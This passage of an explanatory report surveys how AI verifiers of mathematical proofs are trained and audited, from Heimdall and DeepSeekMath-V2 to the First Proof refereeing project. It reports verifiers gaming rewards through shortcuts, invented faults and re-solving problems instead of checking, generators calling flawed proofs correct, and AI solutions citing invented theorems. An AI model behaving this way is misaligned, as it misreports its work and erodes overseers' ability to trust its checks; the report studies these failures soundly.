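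Duan and colleagues instead reduced the amount of judging by skipping easy cases. They gave their verifier several output layers, which start from different random values and so disagree when the verifier is unsure. They sent a solution to QwQ-32B only if the average confidence on some step fell below 95% or the layers disagreed by more than a small threshold. On 100,000 solutions, the resulting verifier matched the score of one trained with full labelling, using half as much labelling. On a larger set of 1.06 million, the method cut labelling by 47%. However, the verifier can be confidently wrong, in which case QwQ-32B never checks the solution.

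### Rewarding verdicts alone

A developer can also omit rationales and step labels and let the verifier learn its own way of checking. Shi and Jin (2025) did this at ByteDance in *Heimdall*. Their verifier reads a problem and a solution, reasons at any length, and ends with 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for an incorrect one. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of +1 if this verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. As in GenRM, the labels come from an answer key.

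Accuracy improved when Shi and Jin dropped problems whose sampled solutions were all wrong or all right. On those problems, the verifier can earn the reward without checking the solution, by recognising that the problem is hard and rejecting every solution, or that it is easy and accepting every solution.

Their verifier's accuracy on solutions to the 2024 AIME contest rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, while its reasoning grew longer. They had used that contest to pick the best version of the verifier, so the 2025 contest is the fairer test. When the verifier checked each solution many times and took a vote, it reached about 97.5% on the 2024 contest and 96.0% on the 2025 one. It learned to go through the steps in order and to test results by putting them back into the problem, without being shown examples of either.

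This removes the cost of writing and filtering rationales, and the verifier isn't limited by a teacher's ability. Training still needs an answer key, and it doesn't check the verifier's reasoning, which creates two problems. As in GenRM, solutions that reach the right answer by luck count as correct, so the verifier loses reward if it objects to their faulty steps. The verifier can also earn full reward by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without finding any mistake. Heimdall's 94.5% accuracy is too high to come from guessing, so its reasoning must usually be useful, but it could be solving the problem again instead of checking the given solution. Human experts found that Heimdall caught most of the issues in a set of proofs, a kind of problem absent from its training, which is some evidence that it also learned to check steps.

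Other teams have varied the reward. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), the verifier rates two solutions from 0 to 10 and is penalized more for confident mistakes. With the usual logarithmic penalty, it loses 2.3 points for rating a wrong solution 9 and 0.9 for rating it 6. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), one model learns both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions, with rewards for both based on the answer key.

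Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, also left out the verifier's reasoning. They wanted to reward answers in subjects such as medicine and economics, where a program often can't match an answer's wording to the key. By their count, simple rules can check only 60.3% of their mathematics problems and 45.4% of problems across many subjects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 verdicts without explanations from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so the method still relies on a teacher model. Both models were given reference answers, which in the college-level set had been written by experts for exams.

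Checking an answer against a reference is easy enough that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly (a kappa above 0.86). But the verifier is given only the last line of the solution, so it can match differently worded answers that mean the same thing but can't check the reasoning behind them.

### Paying for good reasons

Some developers have gone back to human explanations and used them to set the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues, also from the Qwen team, started from expert comparisons of two responses to a request, in which the experts had explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. A judge in training then listed its own reasons before its verdict, and another model matched the two lists one to one. The reward is

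reward = R × (sum of precision at each matching reason) / H

where R is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, H is the number of human reasons, and the precision at a reason is the share of the list up to that point that matches. Suppose that the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match. The precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the reward is 0.42. If the same two reasons came fourth and fifth, it would be 0.16, so the judge has to put the important points first.

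Judges trained this way beat judges trained on verdicts alone by 3 points on one standard test and 7 on another. The method adds little work for annotators if they already explain their choices, as they did for OSReward.

Wang, Wang and colleagues use a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. They had to keep retraining that model as the judge learned, because the judge's critiques drifted away from the earlier ones. They reused the same human critiques throughout, so people didn't have to write new ones. Both methods assume that the human reasons are good. If a solution were beyond the annotators' ability, training on the reward would lead the judge to repeat their mistakes.

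### Shared blind spots

When models replace people as checkers, their mistakes may coincide with those of the generator or of each other. Suppose that two models each miss 20% of wrong solutions. The chance that both miss the same one is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, a second model cuts the rate from 20% to 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 it cuts it to 12%, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't help at all.

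In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied when checking fails. They used 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 others. The verifiers didn't see the answer key. As problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions, but their ability to catch wrong ones didn't change consistently. This is probably because verifiers often work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer is usually wrong, so they reject correct solutions.

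How often a verifier caught wrong solutions depended on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues controlled for difficulty by using problems that every generator sometimes got wrong. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves. Strong ones may miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong. The two Qwen models come from the same developer and may share some tendencies, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern.

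Suppose that 80% of a generator's solutions are right and the verifier accepts 95% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 92% of the solutions it accepts are right. If it rejects only 17%, that figure falls to 82%, compared with 80% for accepting everything. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the same verifier could therefore lose most of the benefit of checking. This would be hard to detect from the acceptance rate, which should rise anyway when the generator improves.

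Using a stronger verifier did not reliably help. On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems were also better checkers. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy averaged over right and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65% as verifiers became more capable. GPT-4o also added little over the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when the generator was strong. Most of these models did not use long reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped, but that strong generators' errors remained harder to catch.

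A different model may be more useful than a stronger one. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how surprising it found the words:

surprise = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the second model gives to each token of the answer. If it gives every token a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 2, and at 0.01 it is 100. The second model writes nothing, so this is much cheaper than a written check, and also cruder. Gorbett and Jana scored it by the chance that a wrong answer is more surprising than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

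On the multiple-choice exams in MMLU, the average score was 0.73, and it hardly depended on how much better the second model was at the questions. The best highlighted result, 0.90, came from Qwen-7B reading answers by OLMo-7B. The models are from different families and are the same size, but Qwen-7B got 72% of the questions right and OLMo-7B got 56%.

On TriviaQA, where models write answers to trivia questions instead of choosing them, a stronger second model did help. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy scored 0.78, and those with a small gap scored 0.59. A model from another family may have learned different wrong answers, but it can't detect a mistake about a fact that neither model has learned. When Qwen-7B read answers by Mistral-7B, which was almost exactly as accurate, the score was 0.42, meaning its surprise was generally lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Mistral-7B's own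 uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same questions.

On grade-school mathematics, surprise scored about 0.62, and the gap in ability between the models had no clear effect. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two answers scored 0.90, but this requires a full solution each time and short answers that a program can compare. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and no second model was weaker than the first. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether a model of equal strength could check the best generators on problems that neither can reliably solve.

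## DeepSeekMath-V2: from expert scores to automatic labels

An answer key is little help in checking proofs, because every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes, for example, ends with the same statement, whether or not the argument works. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to judge the argument itself. The system trained first on scores from mathematicians and finally on labels it produced without their help.

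### Expert scores for proofs

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A general-purpose DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them. Its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so the team had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

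This asks less of an expert than a rationale does, because the expert only has to supply a number. The verifier had to learn to write the explanation. It reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, writes an analysis that lists any faults, and ends with a score. Its reward in reinforcement learning was

reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. If the expert gave 0, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1.

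### Invented faults and meta-verification

This reward does not depend on the content of the analysis. Suppose a proof assumes without justification that some number is even, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that overlooks the assumption, objects to a valid inequality and also gives 0 receives the full reward. GenRM's filter also lets such rationales through, but reinforcement learning makes them more common.

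Shao and colleagues' remedy was meta-verification. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored those as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these scores, and then multiplied its score M into the verifier's reward:

reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M

Under the meta-verifier's instructions, M is 0 if all the faults in the analysis are imaginary. It is 0.5 if only some are imaginary, if the analysis is badly worded, or if its score doesn't fit the faults it lists. Otherwise M is 1. The verifier that flagged the valid inequality as a fault now gets no reward.

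M measures only whether the reported faults are real, not whether the verifier missed any. An analysis that reports no faults therefore gets an M of 1 even if the proof is obviously wrong. The other part of the reward covers this case, because a verifier that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0 gets no reward.

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. But the verifier had just been trained to earn high scores from the meta-verifier, so the average would probably have risen whether the analyses had become more truthful or only more convincing. The verifier's accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same, so it had not become better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

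### A generator that marks its own work

The team next trained a generator, with the verifier's score as the reward. When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The team therefore paid it for honest self-assessment:

reward = F × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and M is the quality of its self-analysis. The table shows the reward from the formula when the format is right and the self-analysis contains no invented faults.

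| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator scores higher for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and highest for repairing the proof. This depends on the verifier being right, since the generator gets full marks for claiming success if the verifier misses a flaw.

### The labelling rule

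As the generator improved, the verifier needed new training labels for harder proofs. Shao and colleagues report that labelling by hand took longer as problems became harder and errors subtler. This is first-hand support for the claim that human checking takes more work as models improve, although they don't say how many hours it took.

They began by having the verifier write several analyses of each proof, so that experts could review the reported faults instead of searching for them, much as OpenAI's contractors had filtered CriticGPT's claims. They then automated the review too:

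1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, a model makes m separate assessments of whether the fault is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
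5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

The rule works like the earlier panel of 14 checkers, in which one person's objection could decide the outcome. If each analysis has a 0.2 probability of catching a real flaw, and the second check always confirms real flaws, then sixteen independent analyses have a 1 − 0.8¹⁶ probability, or about 97%, of catching it at least once.

The second check is needed because running many analyses also produces more false alarms. If each analysis of a valid proof has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent fault, at least one of sixteen will do so for 56% of valid proofs. If meta-verification rejects nine in ten of these false reports, 7.7% of valid proofs will still have a "confirmed" fault. With k = 1, all of these proofs would get the wrong label. With k = 2, at most 0.3% of valid proofs would, and the rest of the 7.7% would go to step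 5. Raising k doesn't cause more flawed proofs to be labeled correct, because a single confirmed fault is enough to prevent a score of 1.

The 97% holds only if the analyses miss flaws independently. Suppose instead that the verifier never detects half of all flaws and catches each of the others with probability 0.4. One analysis still catches a flaw 20% of the time on average, but sixteen together catch it only about 50% of the time, and running more would barely help. If half of the generator's proofs are valid and all of those get a 1, this blind spot raises the share of wrong proofs among those labelled correct from about 3% to a third.

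DeepSeek's models were likely to share blind spots. In each round of training, the generator started as a copy of the verifier, and the next round's verifier started from a model that combined both roles. A misconception could easily pass from the model that writes a proof to the model that labels it.

### Evidence of agreement with experts

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic rule replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues support this directly in only one sentence, where they report that quality checks found the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements. They don't state how many labels they checked, how often the experts agreed, or how many flawed proofs had received a 1. They also leave out the values of n, m and k, the number of experts, and the number of proofs and analyses the experts scored. They don't report how many proofs the rule failed to label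 either, which matters because a rule can agree very well with experts if it discards every difficult case.

The contest results are indirect evidence. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. As of November 2025, the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is a gold-medal score, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

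The experts accepted 20 proofs in full across the three contests, and each had passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, the generator typically identified the real faults in its own work. This suggests that unanimous approval is evidence that a proof is correct. But even if no wrong proof had passed, 20 successes in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. The system had also used a lot of compute to revise these proofs, whereas the labelling rule has to work on whatever the generator writes in training.

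DeepSeek's experts also marked DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, and gave it 61.9% on the harder half. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 57.7% for the same proofs, but this second marking was not fully independent. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek had trained with DeepSeekMath-V2's dataset and reward method, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

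Other teams have since published the kind of figures that DeepSeek left out. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared cheap AI judges with expert grades on 435 proofs and found agreement of 0.61 to 0.73 (Cohen's kappa). The judge that agreed best with experts on one set of proofs agreed worst on another, so a developer can't safely choose a judge based on a single test. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that, for lemmas from research mathematics, experts confirmed only 67–83% of the proofs an AI judge had accepted, depending on the model. The experts reviewed just 44 proofs, however.

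### Auditing the labels in batches

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, gives the most detailed account of checking automatic labels. Three models judged each proof, one of them three times, and the team kept the proof only if all five judgements agreed. The team divided the data into slices, each with a single problem source, generator and prompting method. People then checked a sample of at least 30 proofs from each audited slice. If the human and automatic labels agreed too rarely, the team threw out the whole slice. The required agreement rose from 75% to 90% as the sample grew.

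Twelve of the 30 slices failed, so five matching judgements did not guarantee good labels, even with models from three companies. Agreement averaged 94.3% in the 18 slices that passed, which slightly overstates overall agreement because it excludes the failures.

The audits took less than 100 hours of human work. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling all of the roughly 20,000 proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours. That allows under four minutes per proof, which is quick for olympiad proofs, so the real saving may be larger. A similar audit could have tested DeepSeek's labels with a small fraction of the work required for the expert scoring they replaced.

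### Do better reasons make better verdicts?

DeepSeek's reported scores don't show whether meta-verification improves a verifier's judgement or only its explanations. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) tested this on proofs of university-level problems. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones a small correction would fix. A model then compared each verifier's analysis with the experts', which is easier than judging the analysis unaided, and people agreed with the model's ratings 96.7% of the time.

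Models often rejected invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on imaginary or irrelevant faults. Across the 11 models and settings tested, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the explanation also had to match.

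Kong and colleagues then trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. The first caught 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, and they accepted about the same share of valid ones. This supports DeepSeek's approach, although the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to a few of them. It also didn't remove the need for experts, who annotated about 2,000 proofs for the training. (*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to verifiers that check images.)

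Training on verdicts alone can also degrade a verifier's analyses. Yang and colleagues found that their verifiers began to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves or give a verdict with hardly any argument. Such outputs still earned the reward whenever the verdict was right. In the cases they inspected, training often collapsed within five to ten further steps. They fixed this by having another model, which did not check the mathematics, withhold the reward from garbled analyses.

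A verifier can also learn to recognise the style of bad proofs instead of their errors. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) rewarded an open model for matching human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus. Its F1 score on a separate set of contest proofs rose from 37% to 69%. They then tested it on solutions to short-answer problems, half of which had the right answer. Training cut the share of these right solutions that the model accepted from 67% to 17%. Of all the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. The model had become much stricter but not noticeably better at spotting wrong mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had learned to penalise poor style, such as missing justifications.

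They also showed how easy the shortcuts are to find. One rule rejected any problem containing the word "triangle" and accepted anything else only if it contained a row of three hyphens. It was right 65% of the time on the corpus's test set, better than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models were bad at geometry and the stronger provers happened to use hyphens to separate the parts of a proof.

### One objection is enough

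DeepSeek's search accepted a proof only if it passed every analysis. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, studied this rule on its own and found that its results kept improving as they added checks, while majority voting made little difference. They also developed a version that uses less compute. It checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error, so three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, this version raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

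Mistakes by the human graders caused some of that fall. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and people had marked as fully correct. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed in nine of them and a minor error in another nine, and its objections to the other two were nonsense. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense, so grader error doesn't explain every strict verifier's rejections.

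Experts make mistakes, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of a verifier's accuracy. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus are about 90% accurate, and an open model from OpenAI already matched those labels 88% of the time. A verifier more accurate than the labellers could score lower than one that shared their mistakes.

Long proofs benefit from being divided more thoroughly. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites each proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct, and a final step decides which objections matter. On olympiad proofs, this method caught about 90% of the wrong steps, roughly the same as checking the whole proof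 at once, with fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors had later corrected, it found considerably more of the errors than checking each proof whole. However, rewriting can introduce mistakes, because the model may repair a gap without flagging it or create a new one.

### Errors that every judge missed

NVIDIA built the closest successor to DeepSeekMath-V2. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It uses DeepSeek's search method and most of its reward design, but leaves out the reward for honest self-assessment. Its training data included 236,360 synthetic proof analyses and 52,016 synthetic checks of such analyses. These came from a pipeline built around a newer DeepSeek model, which could produce in bulk the kind of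 judgments that DeepSeek's experts had once made by hand.

Two versions of the system's model, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, each judged a proof eight times during the search. Moshkov and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult ones. A jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct.

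| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 judgements by the imitation-trained version | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| All 16 judgements by both versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of the 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 of the 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The second version helped because it made different mistakes from the first, rejecting six of the eight wrong proofs that the first had accepted. Rejecting four in five correct proofs is tolerable in a search, where a rejected proof stays in the pool and the system can revise it. It would be a serious problem when labelling training data without something like DeepSeek's second check, because most correct proofs would be labelled as flawed.

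A proof that rested on a false claim of symmetry passed even the strictest rule, although an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. Adding a third version of the model didn't help, because the proof got full marks in all 24 judgements. The blind spot from the labelling example therefore also occurs in a real system.

The outside jury caught that error, but at the olympiad it did no better than NVIDIA's own verifiers. Both estimated the system's total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where each proof earned one point. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to model-based verifiers missing the same kinds of errors. The 1.1% in the table may therefore be too low, since the same jury decided which proofs counted as wrong.

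Labels that don't depend on a model's opinion would avoid this problem. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) obtained such labels from the formal language Lean. A model writes a proof in numbered steps, each with an ordinary sentence and the Lean command that carries it out, without seeing whether the commands work. Lean finds the first command that fails. A second model then judges whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code, and the team discards failed proofs that it attributes to the code alone. The verifier trains on the sentences alone, so it can check proofs that nobody has translated into Lean.

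The method produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human labelling. A small verifier trained on these labels beat the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels in four of five tests, including one of olympiad proofs, where it scored 66.4% against 57.0%. The model trained on human labels did better on ProcessBench, whose solutions more closely resemble the ones OpenAI's labellers had marked.

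Lean's approvals are more reliable than its rejections. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found nothing wrong with 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Often the step was sound, but the model writing the Lean code had translated it badly. Lean checked that code correctly, but a model decided how to interpret each failure. The team removed the types of failure most prone to this problem, yet in the two largest remaining types, the reviewer still considered 26 of 60 rejected steps sound.

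## First Proof: experts refereeing AI proofs of research problems

Olympiad problems come with official solutions, which many trained people can use to grade proofs. Far fewer people can judge a proof from current research. First Proof, a project that a group of mathematicians started in 2026, recruits these experts to judge proofs written by AI systems. Its problems come from the work of mathematicians who have solved them but kept the proofs private, so no model can have learned the answers from the internet. The project ran three batches of ten problems that year and judged each batch differently.

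### February: discussion without grades

The organisers posted the February problems online and gave anyone a week to attempt them. Mathematicians discussed the results on Zulip, a chat forum, and their informal consensus served as the verdict in place of formal grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten, but that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

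It was also unclear how much people had contributed. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgement. This selection is a kind of checking, so people had done some of the checking before the public discussion began.

### June: a journal-style review

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure, in which the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times to split up a problem and check drafts. One system was missing a solution because of a technical failure, which left 39 solutions in total.

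The people who wrote the problems suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three per problem, 30 in all. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them reported on each solution, without knowing which system had written it.

Referees had to report on correctness above all, but also on novelty, clarity and credit to earlier work. They then chose one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The middle two were hard to separate, so the organisers supplied a test for any solution with an error. Revisions were minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the error without anyone needing to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

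| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen solutions passed, meaning that they were flawless or needed only minor revisions, and between them they covered seven of the ten problems. (Timeouts corrupted some of the Momus runs, so its row probably understates what the system can do.)

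Abouzaid and colleagues don't report the hours, but thirty people working eight hours a day for two days comes to 480 hours, or about 12 per solution. The published summaries give the number of referees for 24 of the solutions, with an average of 2.5. If the rest were similar, the referees wrote roughly 100 reports and spent nearly five hours on each. By comparison, OSReward's annotators and reviewers needed 43 minutes for a whole recording. The true figure for First Proof could be lower if the referees took long breaks, or higher if they finished reports at home. The estimate also leaves out time spent by the editors and by the separate expert who had refereed each human solution beforehand.

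The referees received what the organisers call modest research funding, but the organisers don't give the amount. *Cost-of-Pass* put the cost of an expert in graduate-level science at $100 an hour. At that rate, the refereeing would have cost $48,000, or about $1,230 per solution. The computing for all four systems cost about $9,100 in total. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost about $12 each, so refereeing one would have cost about a hundred times as much as producing it.

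These reports are the closest thing to human-written rationales for research mathematics, and First Proof publishes them alongside the solutions. But there are very few of them. ThinkPRM was trained on 1,000 synthetic rationales, one per solution. Refereeing 1,000 research proofs as First Proof did would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work by one person with expertise in at least ten fields.

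### What the referees agreed on, and what they wrote

The referees rarely disagreed. The editors' summaries mention only two solutions on which their recommendations differed. On one, a referee said "flawless" and another "minor revisions", which are both passes. On the other, the referees were divided between rejection and major revisions, which are both failures. Another referee wavered between those two ratings before settling on major revisions.

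The referees agreed far more than the AI safety researchers in *TASTE* did on research proposals, and I think this is mostly because of the subject. Whether a proof works is a matter of fact, and a referee who finds a false step can show it to the others. It also helped that the referees had the problem author's own solution, sat in the same building, and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how often experts working alone, without a solution, would reach the same verdict, and it can't rule out an error that all of them missed.

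Some of the reports contain explanations that are much easier to check than they were to find. A Momus solution in metric geometry opened with two inequalities about four-dimensional rectangles. A referee pointed out that multiplying every side length by c multiplies the left-hand sides by c⁴ and the right-hand sides by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. A reader who knows school algebra can confirm this. In a case like this, a written explanation lets many other people benefit from one expert's reading.

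ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about random processes was harder to check. It cited a known result as holding everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning it can have a negligible set of exceptions. The problem's whole difficulty lay in those exceptions. The editors write that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error, and even after someone points it out, a reader needs to know the field to see why it is fatal.

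By my count, at least seven of the 22 failing solutions relied at a crucial point on a source that did not support them. One deduced its answer from an invented theorem, nearly identical to the one it had to prove, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. Abouzaid and colleagues also report that solutions repeatedly gave routine steps in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". A referee therefore has to read a great deal of correct material to reach the few lines that matter, which may contain almost no argument.

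In one such case, the referees ended up doing research themselves. A ProofCouncil solution about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, presented its key claim as a known fact and cited two papers. One proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time thinking about how to prove it. They came up with some ideas but could not pass the solution, because the missing proof would have needed substantial work.

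### Page limits

First Proof limits the time referees spend reading partly by capping the length of proofs. The limit for human proofs was five pages in February, eight in June and 12 in October, and the limit for AI solutions in June was 12. If every June solution had filled its 12 pages, the referees would have read about 1,200 pages in 480 hours, counting each page once per reader. That is 24 minutes a page, and more if the solutions were shorter. At the same pace, a 100-page proof would take each referee 40 hours.

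A proof can stay within a page limit and still be hard to check. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. One referee found a flawless proof "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were unmotivated and tangled. A one-line citation can also add work, since the referee may have to search a 60-page paper to see whether it contains the theorem.

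The limit also affects which problems First Proof can use. Every problem has a short human proof, so we can learn little from the results about how long it would take to referee an AI proof of something that has no short proof.

### October: points off for wrong proofs

In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof, because a rejected solution and a missing one both counted as unsolved. In the October batch, a bad proof could score lower than a blank. About 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a blank scored 0, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct.

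Suppose that a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A system that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from submitting, which beats a blank only if p is above one half. With a penalty of L for a wrong proof, the threshold becomes L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 is therefore fairly mild, since a system still comes out ahead if 49% of its proofs are wrong. To discourage any proof with less than a 90% chance of being right, the penalty would have to be 9.

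First Proof (2026) says the rule is meant to encourage systems to output no answer instead of an incorrect one, and doesn't mention the referees' time. But an expert spends hours on a wrong proof and no time on a blank, so the rule also penalizes systems for part of the time referees spend reading their wrong proofs.

The table shows the results. In the last column, I simplified the scores to 1 for every correct solution and −1 for every other submission. The real scores were averages over referees and were less extreme.

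| System | Submitted | Correct | Simplified total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Siege (Anthropic, using Claude Opus 5.5) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanize (using the open model Kimi K3) | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege declined five of the ten problems. On the simplified scoring it finishes ahead of MerLean, which solved one more problem but submitted six failures. Siege's choices don't look random, since the five problems it declined include both of those that Jiang and colleagues' own harness failed to solve within its first time limit. But only three of its five submissions were right, so it was not especially cautious about what it submitted.

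It is hard to say how much of this the rule caused. Siege did not take part in June, so there is no earlier behaviour to compare with. The other four systems submitted everything, including Humanize, whose solutions all contained major errors. A system can respond to a penalty only if it can estimate its own chance of being right, and models tend to judge their own work leniently. The headline results also count only solved problems, which makes a blank no better than a wrong proof, so a developer who mainly wants a high count still has a reason to submit everything.

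Solutions became cheaper to produce, but reading them took as long as before. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's in June. Thirty people again spent two days reading, or about 11 person-hours for each of the 45 solutions. At $100 an hour, reading one of GPT-6 Astra's solutions would have cost about 300 times as much as producing it. The better systems' solutions were not easy to read either, and a third of ProofCouncil's received negative average scores for exposition.

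### When nobody holds a solution

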